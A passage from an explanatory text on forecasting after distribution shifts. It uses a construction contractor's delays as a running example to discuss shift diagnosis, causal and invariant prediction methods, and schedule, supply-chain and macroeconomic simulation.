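After an alarm, the forecaster needs to know what changed. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) compare a model's errors on the kinds of cases common both before and after the shift. To find these, they train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their inputs alone, then give the most weight to cases it can't confidently assign to either group.

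Suppose a contractor's average error rises from 10 days on old projects to 40 on new ones. On the kinds of project common to both periods, the error was 15 days before and is 35 now. The 30-day increase then splits into three parts:

- 5 days (from 10 to 15) because difficult but familiar projects have become more common
- 20 days (from 15 to 35) because the relation between inputs and delay has changed
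- 5 days (from 35 to 40) because some new projects are unlike those in the training data

Each part suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had jobs, and its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. The method attributed much of the loss to a changed relation. Adding education level, which the researchers had deliberately left out, raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the method attributed the loss mainly to changed inputs. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers knew which remedy to try because they had created these shifts themselves, whereas a contractor who learns that the relation has changed still has to work out that the missing variable is steel.

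Treating the wrong kind of shift can cancel out any gain. Cai and colleagues used satellite images to examine a method that trains a network to represent old and new images similarly. The method reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and overall it did no better than ordinary training.

Other methods give more detail about what changed. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, identify the inputs whose relation to the outcome has changed, using few new cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether some subgroups lost much more accuracy than others. In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) checks for changes in the mix of borrowers and in the inputs, then attributes the remaining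 loss of performance to a changed relation between inputs and outcome, although that remainder also includes any measurement errors from the earlier steps.

The answer can also depend on assumptions about cause and effect. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) attributes losses using a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and includes a test with the arrow between input and outcome reversed. The reversed graph has no term for P(y|x), so if only P(y|x) has changed, the method has to assign the loss to P(y) and P(x|y). All these methods need outcomes from after the break, so none can explain a failure on the day it starts.

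### Temporary or lasting?

A large break is easy to notice. An error of 60 days takes the contractor's CUSUM from 0 to 55 in one step, past the threshold of 40. But a one-month lorry strike would cause the same jump. If the next project is also 60 days late, the sum rises to 110; if it is on time, the sum falls to 50. The next outcome therefore shows whether the shock has already ended, but not whether it will end later.

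The breakdown test has the opposite weakness. A single month can't trigger the alarm, even if it is the start of a lasting break. If one month has an enormous loss and the other 15 are normal, the average surprise loss and its standard deviation grow together, so t stays at about 1 however large the shock.

Past shocks can help show whether a drop is likely to last. Suppose sales at the depot described earlier fall from 100 pallets a month to 60, and a fifth of such drops in the past were permanent. The others had a one-in-three chance of ending each month. In the first month, the chance that the drop is permanent is 20%. If sales are still low in the fourth month, it is 46%, and it rises to 74% by the seventh and 96% by the twelfth. In the first month, the average forecast is about 71 pallets for the next month and 92 for a year ahead, so the drop calls for a large correction to the next-month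 forecast and a small one to the year-ahead forecast. Neither average is a likely outcome, and a planner would do better to prepare for both 60 and 100.

The "fifth" is hard to estimate because few firms have seen enough comparable shocks. Georgia's highway officials faced this problem too. By October 2022 they had rejected and deferred some bids because they were 40% above projections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Road project costs are on the rise in Georgia*. Waiting saves money if high prices are temporary, but the state's average routine maintenance contract was 45% larger in 2023 than in fiscal 2020. Some of that increase may reflect bigger jobs, since the number of contracts fell from 238 to 139. The decision to retrain a model also depends on how long the shock will last, because a model refitted just before the shock ends will soon be wrong again.

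## Do causal features make forecasts more robust?

Refitting a model after a break takes time and new data, so a forecaster would prefer a model that still works after one. One proposal is to use only causal features, meaning inputs that influence the outcome. If a model includes every direct cause of the outcome, then P(y | causes) describes how the world produces that outcome. A change elsewhere may make some combinations of causes more common, but the same causes should still lead to the same results. The break then causes only covariate shift, and the fitted relation stays correct. Economists have discussed this property as "autonomy" since Haavelmo's work in the 1940s.

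### A consequence that stops predicting

Suppose a contractor forecasts each project's final delay, y, halfway through the work. It records x, the number of days by which the steel arrived late, which is a cause of the delay. It also records z, the number of extra days the site manager has asked the client for, which is a consequence of the project falling behind. In ordinary years

$$y = x + u, \qquad z = y + e$$

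Here u is the effect of all other problems, with a standard deviation of 9 days, and e is the manager's misjudgement, with a standard deviation of 3 days. Both average zero and follow a bell curve.

A regression on x alone forecasts a delay of x days, with a typical error of 9 days. A regression on both inputs gives

$$\hat{y} = 0.1x + 0.9z$$

and its typical error is only about 2.8 days. The request gets most of the weight because it reflects every problem on the site, including those the contractor doesn't record.

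Then a shortage begins, and the client grants all projects an automatic extension. Managers stop filing requests, so z is always 0. A project whose steel arrives 40 days late will still finish about 40 days late. The regression on x alone predicts this, but the regression on both inputs predicts a delay of 4 days.

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use an example of the same form and point out that only the rule based on the cause alone has a bounded error no matter how the consequence behaves. But in ordinary years, this protection makes the contractor's error about three times as large.

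### Finding stable inputs by comparing environments

The contractor may not know which inputs are causes. Several methods compare environments, which are parts of the data gathered under different conditions, such as different regions or periods. Some try to identify the causes, while others try to achieve the same robustness without identifying them.

**Invariant causal prediction**, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced, works as follows:

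1. Take every possible subset of the inputs, including the empty one.
2. Fit a regression on each subset, and test whether its errors have the same distribution in every environment.
3. Keep the subsets that pass, and report only the inputs that appear in all of them.

Say the contractor works in two regions, and steel deliveries are reliable in one and erratic in the other. With enough projects, the only subsets that pass are x alone and x together with z. The only input in both is x, so the method correctly reports steel. If the regions were identical, every subset would pass, even the empty one, and the method would report nothing.

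The method is deliberately cautious, to limit the probability of reporting an input that isn't a cause. The forecaster doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but the method assumes that the differences don't act directly on the outcome or on a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. The number of subsets to test doubles with each added input, so 20 inputs require more than a million tests.

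**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) doesn't test subsets. It trains a model f to have a low error in each environment e, with a penalty if a simple rescaling of the forecasts would help:

$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R^e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment e. If multiplying all the forecasts by 0.95 would reduce the error in one region, the slope in the second term isn't zero, and the term adds a penalty to the loss. The number λ sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. Because f can be a neural network, the method can combine inputs such as the pixels of an image, none of which is a cause by itself.

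IRM also allows the amount of noise to differ between environments. Suppose the variance of u is twice as large in the second region. The best weights on x and z are then about 0.05 and 0.95 there, compared with 0.1 and 0.9 in the first region, while the best weight on x alone is 1 in both. Invariant causal prediction would reject even x alone, because the spread of the errors differs between regions. But the contractor would need many projects to distinguish a weight of 0.95 from 0.9. IRM's main guarantee covers only linear models with sufficiently diverse training environments, according to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021).

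**Anchor regression**, from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, is a compromise between ordinary regression and a purely causal model. The "anchor" is a variable that the rest of the system doesn't influence, such as the time period. If $r_i$ is the error on project i and $\bar r_i$ is the average error in that project's period, the method minimises

$$\sum_i \left[ (r_i - \bar r_i)^2 + \gamma\, \bar r_i^{\,2} \right]$$

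With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that all projects in a period share, the kind a break causes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, the resulting model has the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts that are in the same directions as past ones and up to about √γ times as large.

In one example, a hidden variable raises both the input and the outcome. The true effect of the input is 1, but least squares estimates 1.67 because it also picks up the hidden variable's influence. The table gives mean squared errors, calculated from the example's equations, for shifts of different sizes in the input. The sizes are multiples of the shifts in the training data.

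| Model | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| True causal effect | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal model has the same error whatever the shift, but that error is lower than anchor regression's only when the shift is more than about 3.5 times as large as those in training. For moderate shifts, using the causal model sacrifices accuracy for more robustness than is needed.

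All these methods need some relation to stay the same. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) explains that a forecaster with no data from the new conditions has to make some assumption of this kind. The methods compare past environments to learn which relations stay the same, so they can't estimate the effect of a cause that never varied, such as material availability before the steel mill closed.

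### A test on 16 datasets

Nastl and Hardt tested the argument in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, benefits and politics, most of them from the TableShift benchmark. They used published research to sort the inputs for each task. In the diabetes task, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causal. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", because diabetes can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as "anti-causal", meaning a consequence of the disease.

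They trained many kinds of model on each set of inputs, then measured accuracy on familiar groups and on a group missing from training. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the inputs had the best accuracy on both, within the margin of error. These models also lost less accuracy when moving to the new group, and in seven tasks their drop was significantly smaller than that of the causal models. The causal models had a smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they gave nearly every patient the same prediction.

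Even anti-causal inputs, which are consequences of the outcome being predicted, improved accuracy on the new group when added to the causal ones. This held in all five tasks that had such inputs. IRM and four related methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

The causal models performed poorly partly because they had too little information. The strict causal set included 5 of the 7,491 available inputs for hospital deaths and 4 of 25 for diabetes. Reddy and colleagues later ran their own tests with the same classification of inputs. The table gives the average accuracy of XGBoost.

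| Inputs | Familiar groups | New groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal inputs. The remaining inputs added only 0.3 points on new groups, and a neural network did slightly better without them (73.8%) than with them (73.3%). These results are strong evidence against discarding every input whose causal role is uncertain, but much weaker evidence that clearly non-causal inputs help.

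The new groups in these tasks were mostly regions, institutions or kinds of people, so the study doesn't measure what happens after a sudden disruption. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data like these, because the recorded inputs seldom include every cause and the groups differ in more than their inputs.

### Why the other inputs helped

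*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of model. Many inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most, while for many non-causal inputs it hardly changed. Either some labels were wrong or hidden confounders affected these relations.

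They then simulated a case in which the causal model should win. With one non-causal input v in place of their several, the rule is

$$y = ax + k\,v + \text{noise}$$

In training, k was 1. The model with both inputs did better than the model using only x when k stayed at 1 in the test, but worse when k flipped to −1.

If x and v are unrelated and average zero, the full model's extra squared error is proportional to (1 − k)², while the causal model's is proportional to k². The full model therefore remains better until k falls to ½, when the non-causal relation has lost half its strength. A complete reversal is a very favourable test for the causal model. The formula would be the same if v were causal, so the simulation shows an advantage for stable inputs over unstable ones rather than for causal inputs specifically.

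Reddy and colleagues attribute Nastl and Hardt's results to changes in hidden confounders, which can lead to prediction errors even if all of a model's inputs are causes of the outcome.

For example, suppose each long-lead item adds 10 days to a project's delay, and so does each week that local suppliers are behind, which the contractor doesn't record. In region A, suppliers are 8 weeks behind and projects average two long-lead items, so the average delay is 100 days. In region B, suppliers are 2 weeks behind and projects average six items, so the average delay is 80 days. If the number of items has a standard deviation of 1 within each region, a regression on the pooled projects gives

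$$\hat{y} = 98 - 2x$$

where x is now the number of items. Items appear to shorten delays because the region with more of them has better suppliers. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In a similar simulation by Reddy and colleagues, ordinary regression got the direction wrong, and so did IRM.

Now suppose the contractor also records the quoted wait for windows, which matches the suppliers' backlog. Windows don't delay the steelwork, but with this input the regression correctly estimates 10 days of delay per item and 10 days per week of waiting. In a new region where the wait is 12 weeks, a project with three items will be 150 days late. The regression with the window wait forecasts this exactly, while the one using only the item count forecasts 92 days. The window wait is a stand-in, or proxy, for the hidden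 variable. Last month's delay, which gave better forecasts than the contractor's regression after the steel mill closed, worked the same way.

A proxy is useful only while it follows the hidden variable. If a glass factory closes while steel remains plentiful, the model will forecast delays that never happen. The evidence that hidden confounders explain the shifts in the real datasets is also indirect. Reddy and colleagues found that the inputs, the outcomes and the relations between them had all shifted in eight datasets. A changing confounder would cause this, but so could several separate changes. They used a language model to generate possible confounders.

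### Using causes as a guide

A forecaster can also favour likely causes without excluding other inputs. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds new inputs by transforming and combining the recorded ones, for example multiplying two together. The system first estimates a causal graph from the data and sorts the inputs into direct causes, indirect causes and others. It then searches for useful combinations, giving a larger reward to those built from likely causes. It can still keep a combination of non-causal inputs if that combination improves accuracy enough.

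Using US census survey data, they trained the system on California and tested it on another state, or trained it on 2014 data and tested it on 2018 data. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms.

| Task and change | Raw inputs, before → after | Causally guided inputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Ohio | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| Employment, California to Texas | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
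| Income, 2014 to 2018 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.79 → 0.72 |

Models using causally guided inputs kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original score, compared with 82.3% to 86.8% for models using raw inputs. A similar system without causal guidance kept only 49.0% to 77.9%, so building inputs from correlations alone can make a model more fragile than using raw inputs.

This doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the system keeps non-causal inputs available. The causal graph's contribution to the gain under a shift is less clear. In a separate experiment, groups based on the graph improved the score by 5% to 12% over random groups of the same size, while groups based on correlation improved it by 2% to 6%. That experiment apparently didn't involve a shift, and the census test didn't include a version of the system with correlation-based groups. Three comparisons are also a small sample, and none of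 them was across an abrupt break.

Malarkkan and colleagues also tested the system's limits. It kept its advantage when they changed the effects of the causes by a factor of 0.1 or 0.3, but lost it at 0.5. Results with hidden confounders were mixed. In one simulation, the guided system's lead over the unguided one shrank from 4.3% to 1.2% as they removed more of the true causes, and in another test the guided system was 4.0% worse.

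### The cost of Hong Kong schools

Many construction cost models leave out economic inputs, which are the most likely to change abruptly. Wang, Asghari and colleagues (2022) studied 98 public school projects from 1999 to 2019 in *Investigating Effects of Economic Factors on Construction Cost Estimation*. Seven inputs described the project, including its floor area, location and number of classrooms. The other six were consumer prices, the Hang Seng stock index, the lending rate, construction wages and two indices of tender prices, which are the prices builders bid for work. The researchers also added a smoothed version and a simple trend forecast of each of these six except the lending rate.

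| Model | MAPE without economic inputs | MAPE with them |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 26.2% | 12.9% |
| Random forest | 26.2% | 10.8% |
| Linear regression | 35.2% | 13.8% |
| Support vector machine | 27.8% | 26.4% |

The neural network's six most important inputs were all economic. Consumer prices came first, then the Hang Seng index and the two tender indices. With only the top four inputs, the network's error was still just 13.8%.

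But the "cost" in these data is an estimate of the final cost, and the government department that handled the projects also compiles one of the tender indices, partly to help adjust building costs for estimates. If its estimators used the index, the model may partly have reproduced their method. Wang and colleagues also split the projects at random, so the model could learn the price level in a given year from other schools estimated at about the same time. Any series that generally rises over two decades can help distinguish early projects from late ones. The results show that a cost model needs information about the price level, but they don't show that this model would have stayed accurate after a sudden change in prices.

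Most of the top inputs are not strictly causes of building costs. Consumer prices and building costs rise together largely because they share causes, such as wages and energy prices. Share prices may reflect how much risk builders expect, as Wang and colleagues suggest, but they don't directly determine building costs. A tender index is an average of building prices, so it is closer to a measure of the outcome than a cause of it. Wages and the lending rate are more plausible causes, but neither was in the top four. Because the top inputs are mostly proxies, they could fail when a disruption breaks their relationship with building costs, such as a stock market crash during a materials shortage.

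Even a true cause improves a forecast only if its value is known when the forecast is made. The contractor knows the number of long-lead items by then, but it has to predict how scarce steel will be next spring. In the earlier rule, the delay rises by 60 days as material availability falls from 1 to 0. If the contractor expects availability to be 0.8 and it turns out to be 0.3, the forecast will be 30 days too low, even if the rule is correct.

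Wang and colleagues handled this problem by extending each index's recent trend in a straight line to one year ahead. That works until the trend breaks, as it did for US highway costs in 2021. The error in the projected index then carries into the cost model's forecast.

A causal input is still useful when nobody can forecast it, because the contractor can calculate the delay for several possible values, from plentiful steel to none. Proxies are less suitable for this, since lowering the Hang Seng index in the model doesn't show what a steel shortage would do.

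### Which breaks a causal model survives

| What changes | Does a model using only recorded causes survive? |
|---|---|
| A consequence or proxy stops following the outcome, as when managers stop requesting extra time | Yes, and this is where it has the largest advantage |
| A recorded cause takes unusual values, such as steel arriving later than ever | Yes, if the fitted relation still holds at those values and the forecaster knows them |
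| An unrecorded cause changes, as when suppliers fall behind | No, and a model with a good proxy may do better |
| A cause starts to have a different effect, as when managers begin ordering earlier | No |
| Something new acts directly on the outcome, such as a customs check that adds 10 days to every delivery | No |

Genetics provides some evidence for the first case, because biologists can alter one gene and observe the others. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) predicted the activity of one gene from that of others. When the test experiments had altered a non-causal input, a model built on a stable subset of inputs made less severe mistakes than one fitted to all the pooled data. Nastl and Hardt suggest that predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system may be a more everyday example. A construction firm that changes its reporting software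 could face the same problem.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated a shift in a hidden confounder, like the third case in the table. Forecasts based on the true causal effect were worse than those from ordinary least squares, however large the shift was.

Since nobody knows which kind of break will come next, a contractor could run both models and track the difference between their forecasts. In the example with requests for extra time, the forecasts normally differ by about 8.5 days. When the requests stop, the forecasts for the project with late steel are 40 and 4 days, more than four times the usual difference. The contractor can see this before the project finishes, and has reason to find out why the requests stopped before relying on either forecast.

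## Can simulation supply the disruptions that history lacks?

A contractor with no record of a steel shortage can still work out some of its effects, because nobody can erect a steel frame before the steel arrives, whatever caused the delay. A simulation applies rules like this to conditions that have never occurred. Planners simulate a particular project or supply chain under an assumed shock, and researchers train forecasting models on simulated histories that contain breaks.

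### Simulating a schedule

Suppose a small building needs three activities. The foundations take F = 12 weeks. The steel takes S = 10 weeks to arrive, while the foundation work is going on. Erecting the frame takes E = 8 weeks and can't start until the other two have finished. The length of the project is

$$T = \max(F, S) + E = 12 + 8 = 20 \text{ weeks}$$

If steel delivery slips from 10 to 20 weeks, the project takes 28 weeks. The 10-week slip adds only 8 weeks because the steel delivery had 2 weeks to spare, which planners call float.

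Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation with random durations:

1. Choose a range of possible durations for each activity, with their probabilities.
2. Draw one duration for each activity.
3. Work through the schedule, starting each activity when the ones it depends on have finished, and note when the project ends.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The share of runs that end by a given date estimates the chance of meeting it.

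Suppose each activity has a 20% chance of running late. Late foundations take 18 weeks, late steel takes 20 and a late frame takes 12. If the delays are independent, the activities will rarely all run late together. But a general shortage of materials and workers could delay them all at once. Suppose the chance of such a shortage is 20%, and each activity has a 60% chance of running late during a shortage and a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance for each activity is still 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

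| Length of project | Chance if delays are independent | Chance if delays share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 51% | 60% |
| 24 weeks | 13% | 8% |
| 26 weeks | 13% | 8% |
| 28 weeks | 16% | 12% |
| 30 weeks | 3% | 4% |
| 32 weeks | 4% | 8% |

The shared cause doubles the chance of the worst outcome. It also makes an on-time finish more likely and slightly lowers the average length, from 23.4 to 23.1 weeks, so a contractor who looked only at the average would miss the added risk. If a shortage has already begun, only the runs with a shortage are relevant, and in those the chance of 32 weeks is 36%.

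The effect is much larger in long schedules. For 100 activities in sequence, each with a standard deviation of one day, the total duration has a standard deviation of 10 days if the activities are independent and about 55 days if every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

### Where the durations come from

nPlan learns the durations from its collection of more than 750,000 construction schedules, which contain over 2 billion activities. It treats each schedule as a network in which the points are activities and the links are constraints between them. Its models forecast how long each activity will take, and large-scale simulation combines these forecasts into a distribution of end dates for the project. The company's description of the method includes no accuracy figures.

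A shortage makes the learned durations outdated but has less effect on the order of the work. In principle, a planner could replace the learned delivery time with 20 weeks and keep the rest of the simulation.

Most builders have no such collection. Vu, Rauf and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Construction Management*, needed only one project's schedule, for a power transmission line in Sweden with about 1,000 tasks. They randomly varied the planned duration of each task within limits set by the user, and let delays pass to later tasks once the spare time in the schedule had run out. They ran the simulation 100 times and trained a neural network on the results. Each week they reran the simulation from the progress so far, and the network ranked the simulated paths by how well they matched what had happened on site. Moving the work to a graphics processor cut the time for 100 runs from 33 hours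 to 5 minutes, so a manager could test many scenarios in a day.

On later stages of the project, the predicted task times had an average error of 28 days and a typical error (root mean squared error) of 47 days. The study calls this high accuracy because the predictions explained 92% of the variation in actual times (R² = 0.92). But a high R² is easy to get when tasks are spread over a long project. By the usual formula, the actual times had a standard deviation of about 166 days, so a schedule that put every task 47 days too early would have the same R². The study doesn't report how accurate the original schedule was, so the network's contribution is unclear.

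A hundred runs is also a small sample for judging rare outcomes. An outcome with an 8% chance would appear in about 8 runs, but 3 or 13 wouldn't be unusual. More runs would fix this, but they wouldn't add causes that the model leaves out. Site managers told the researchers that such a model might struggle with weather and regulation, and the team left weather to future work.

### Simulating a supply chain

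Discrete-event simulation follows orders, stock and deliveries through time. Its clock jumps from one event to the next, since nothing changes in between:

1. Record the starting state, such as the stock in each warehouse, and list the events already due.
2. Move the clock to the earliest event.
3. Update the state and add any events that follow from it. When a delivery reaches an idle workshop, for example, work restarts, and the simulation adds the date when the workshop will need its next batch.
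4. Return to step 2 until the period ends.

Suppose a workshop uses one batch of steel a week and orders a replacement each time. Delivery takes two weeks, so the workshop normally has three batches in its yard and two on the way. Then the mill closes for six weeks. The five batches last until the end of week 5. The mill reopens at the end of week 6 and its steel arrives at the end of week 8, so the workshop is idle for three weeks. If all five waiting orders arrive together, the yard then has more steel than usual.

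A closure of up to three weeks would have caused no idle time, but a twelve-week closure would have caused nine weeks of idle time. A forecasting model trained only on short closures would therefore predict no idle time for a long one. The simulation can predict the effect of a long closure because it includes the stock and the delivery time.

To find such thresholds, planners vary both the length and location of the disruption. *A Resilience Analysis of a Medical Mask Supply Chain* used three scenarios for the spread of a pandemic: the factory closes, the disruption reaches the distribution centres, and demand rises tenfold. Each disruption lasted 30, 45 or 60 days. The researchers ran 21 experiments, repeating each 100 times to reduce random variation.

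Running a simulation many times can't correct a wrong assumption about how firms respond. If the workshop could switch to another mill at once, it might never stand idle. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) examines this problem in the car industry with a model that simulates each firm's decisions separately. A loose rule for finding substitutes may be reasonable in a small network, but in the study's network it gives the median lost input about 31,000 possible replacements, so simulated firms will recover too easily. The study uses a stricter rule, which requires data on the products each firm can supply.

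### A simulation tested by the lockdown

On 21 May 2020, a team at Oxford and elsewhere published a simulation of the UK lockdown, forecasting that second-quarter GDP would be 21.5% below its level at the end of 2019. The official estimate later put the fall at 22.1%. The median forecast from other institutions and financial firms was 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) revisits the forecast to explain why it was so accurate.

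Their model divides the economy into 55 industries. Each simulated day, industries adjust their workforce, order supplies and produce as much as their workers and stocks allow. An industry that can't fill all its orders shares its output among customers in proportion to what they ordered.

The hardest choice was how to model an industry that runs out of an input. Many models assume that an industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, so losing any one of them stops production. Economic statistics count restaurants as an input to steelmaking, probably because steel firms have canteens and entertain clients, so in these models steel output would collapse when restaurants close. Other models let firms substitute one input for another, which could allow them to replace iron with restaurant meals and keep making steel. The team asked industry analysts which inputs each industry could do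 without for two months, and let only the shortage of critical inputs stop production.

This choice strongly affected the result. With severe shocks and fixed recipes, the simulated economy collapsed almost completely. With small shocks and easy substitution, it had no deep recession. An accurate total could therefore come from two errors that cancel. Pichler and colleagues offer some reassurance: they tried many alternatives with hindsight and found that the original version forecast the total about as well as any of them. But the original version's errors for single industries averaged 14 percentage points, and even the revised model failed for vehicle manufacturing and air transport.

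The forecast also came two months into the lockdown, so the model did not have to predict that one would happen. The team supplied estimates of how far each industry's labour supply and demand had fallen, and the model calculated the consequences.

Simulating several shocks together can show effects that don't appear when each is simulated separately. In *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), the original version of the study, supply shocks alone did more damage than supply and demand shocks combined. After the first eleven days, output was roughly 5% lower without the demand shocks, probably because consumers who buy less leave more of the scarce goods for industries that need them. Adding up the losses from separate simulations would therefore have overestimated the total.

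### Training on simulated histories

A firm has only one history, but a simulator can produce millions, each with its own disruptions. A model trained on these simulated histories might learn to forecast after a disruption, even if the firm has never been through one.

Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, tried this with TabPFN, the network that learns from artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases, and it predicts new ones without further training. The team made the relations within each artificial table change over time:

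1. Draw a random causal model, in which each variable depends on its causes and every link has a weight.
2. Select a few links, and draw a second random model that takes the date as its input and calculates how much their weights change.
3. Generate cases for a series of dates, choosing some variables as inputs and one as the outcome.
4. Give the network the earlier cases and train it to predict the later ones.

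Suppose the delay per long-lead item has been 10, 11, 12 and 13 days in successive years. If each year had the same number of similar projects, a regression on all four years would estimate 11.5 days. A network trained on shifting tables can learn to continue the trend and estimate 14 days.

The team trained the network on about 30.7 million artificial tables, then tested it on 8 synthetic and 10 real datasets. The table compares the network's predictions for later periods with the best result from other methods, including ordinary TabPFN and gradient boosting. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

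| Measure | Synthetic data, best other method → new network | Real data, best other method → new network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.5% → 75.4% | 71.2% → 73.6% |
| AUC | 0.749 → 0.844 | 0.820 → 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 → 0.126 | 0.083 → 0.062 |

The gains were large on synthetic data and small on real data, where the new network ranked cases hardly any better than the best alternative. Its better calibration may matter more, because models are often overconfident after a shift. Helli and colleagues suggest that the synthetic tests had stronger shifts on average and that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. The simulated relations also change gradually, and a gradual series such as 10, 11, 12 and 13 days gives no sign of a sudden event like a mill closure.

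Other simulators include sudden changes. *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models* (2026) generates series with switches between regimes and deliberate interventions, but its experiments are preliminary. Two studies of the US economy provide more evidence.

In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) first trained a small network on about ten million simulated series, some with steps, spikes or regime switches. At each forecast date, they then adjusted it using series simulated from models fitted to the figures published by then. Its training therefore included no outcomes from after the forecast date, which rules out contamination. Across 123 monthly series from 1999 to 2024, its median error was 3% lower than that of a simple model using each series' latest value. For forecasts a year ahead, the advantage was only 0.5%.

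The gains for employment and interest rates came mostly around the 2001 recession and the 2008–2009 financial crisis. For one-month-ahead payroll employment, the error over the whole period was 25% lower. The network was less accurate than the simple model on the federal funds rate in 2022–2023, when the rate rose steadily. This pattern is consistent with a benefit from training on simulated breaks, but the adjustment at each date could also explain it. Carriero and colleagues left out forecasts for January to June 2020, so the results don't cover the most abrupt break in the period.

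In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025), Chib, Tan and Zhang tested neural networks on a period that included the pandemic. They fitted a theoretical model of the US economy to data from 1947 to 1959 and used it to simulate 10,000 histories of 1,000 quarters each. They then trained the networks on a mixture of 90% simulated data and 10% real data ending in 2017. The networks forecast which of ten ranges a variable would fall into in each of the next 31 quarters.

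For interest rates, the network was right in 22 quarters, compared with 15 for a vector autoregression. For output growth, the network was right in 4 quarters and the autoregression in 2, while guessing would be right in about 3. The networks gave the actual outcomes a higher probability than the autoregression did for five of the seven variables. When the team cut the share of simulated data from 90% to 10%, these probabilities fell for six of the seven. Simulated data therefore helped, but the scores average calm and turbulent quarters together, and output growth stayed almost unpredictable.

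Simulated training data are most useful when real data are scarce. In *SynForecast*, a network trained only on simulated series had up to 34% less error than the same network trained on a few dozen real observations per series. With the full real history, training on real data worked better at every frequency tested, from hourly to quarterly. A classical statistical method was better than either network in nine of ten comparisons. The simulated series were intended to resemble ordinary data, so the 34% isn't an estimate of the benefit after a disruption.

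### Telling the model when the change happens

Forecasters sometimes know the date of a break beforehand, as with a new tariff or customs check. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowing the date helps networks that learn in context, as TabPFN does, using only the cases in their input.

They first trained networks on simulated sequences of 30 cases, in which one linear rule replaced another somewhere between the 10th and 20th case. One version of the network received the exact position of the change in advance, and another received it just after the change. A third received only the range of possible positions, and a fourth received no information about the position.

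In tests where the rule changed after the 12th case, the network with advance notice stopped using the old rule immediately, and its error rose only to the level of a forecaster with no data. The other three networks kept using the old rule, and their errors were almost ten times as high. The one that was notified a case after the change then caught up immediately, while the other two needed several more cases.

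When the date is unknown, the best forecast is a weighted average over the possible dates:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_k \alpha_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the forecast that uses only cases after date k, and $\alpha_k$ is the probability, given the data so far, that the change happened on that date. If a change in March implies a delay of 110 days and has a 70% chance, and a change in May implies 90 days and has a 30% chance, the forecast is the weighted average, 104 days. Dudley and colleagues prove that a network of the right design can come as close to this average as desired. Their trained networks nearly matched it in the simulations.

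They then used an existing version of TabPFN, without retraining it, to forecast infectious diseases in Thailand. The data, from 1980 to 2021, included several changes in government policy. Each test covered 30 time steps around one change, and the model also received the other episodes as examples. At each step it forecast the next three values. One version of the input included the distance in time to the policy change, which the baseline left out.

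Including the date cut the average error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change that extended past it. The advantage faded as observations from the new regime came in. In a second test, adding the number of business days to the nearest US Federal Reserve announcement reduced errors in next-day forecasts of the federal funds rate and the S&P 500.

The disease test gave the model a lot of help. Every version, including the baseline, received the direction in which the policy was expected to move cases. The examples could include episodes from later years, which would not have been available at the time. The team didn't retrain TabPFN on simulated breaks, so the 25% measures the value of knowing the date rather than the value of such training. A contractor could use the method for a customs check with a published start date. For a mill that closes without warning, a closer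 guide is the simulated case in which the network receives the date afterwards. The network still avoided large errors in several cases there.

### Can a simulator include shocks nobody imagined?

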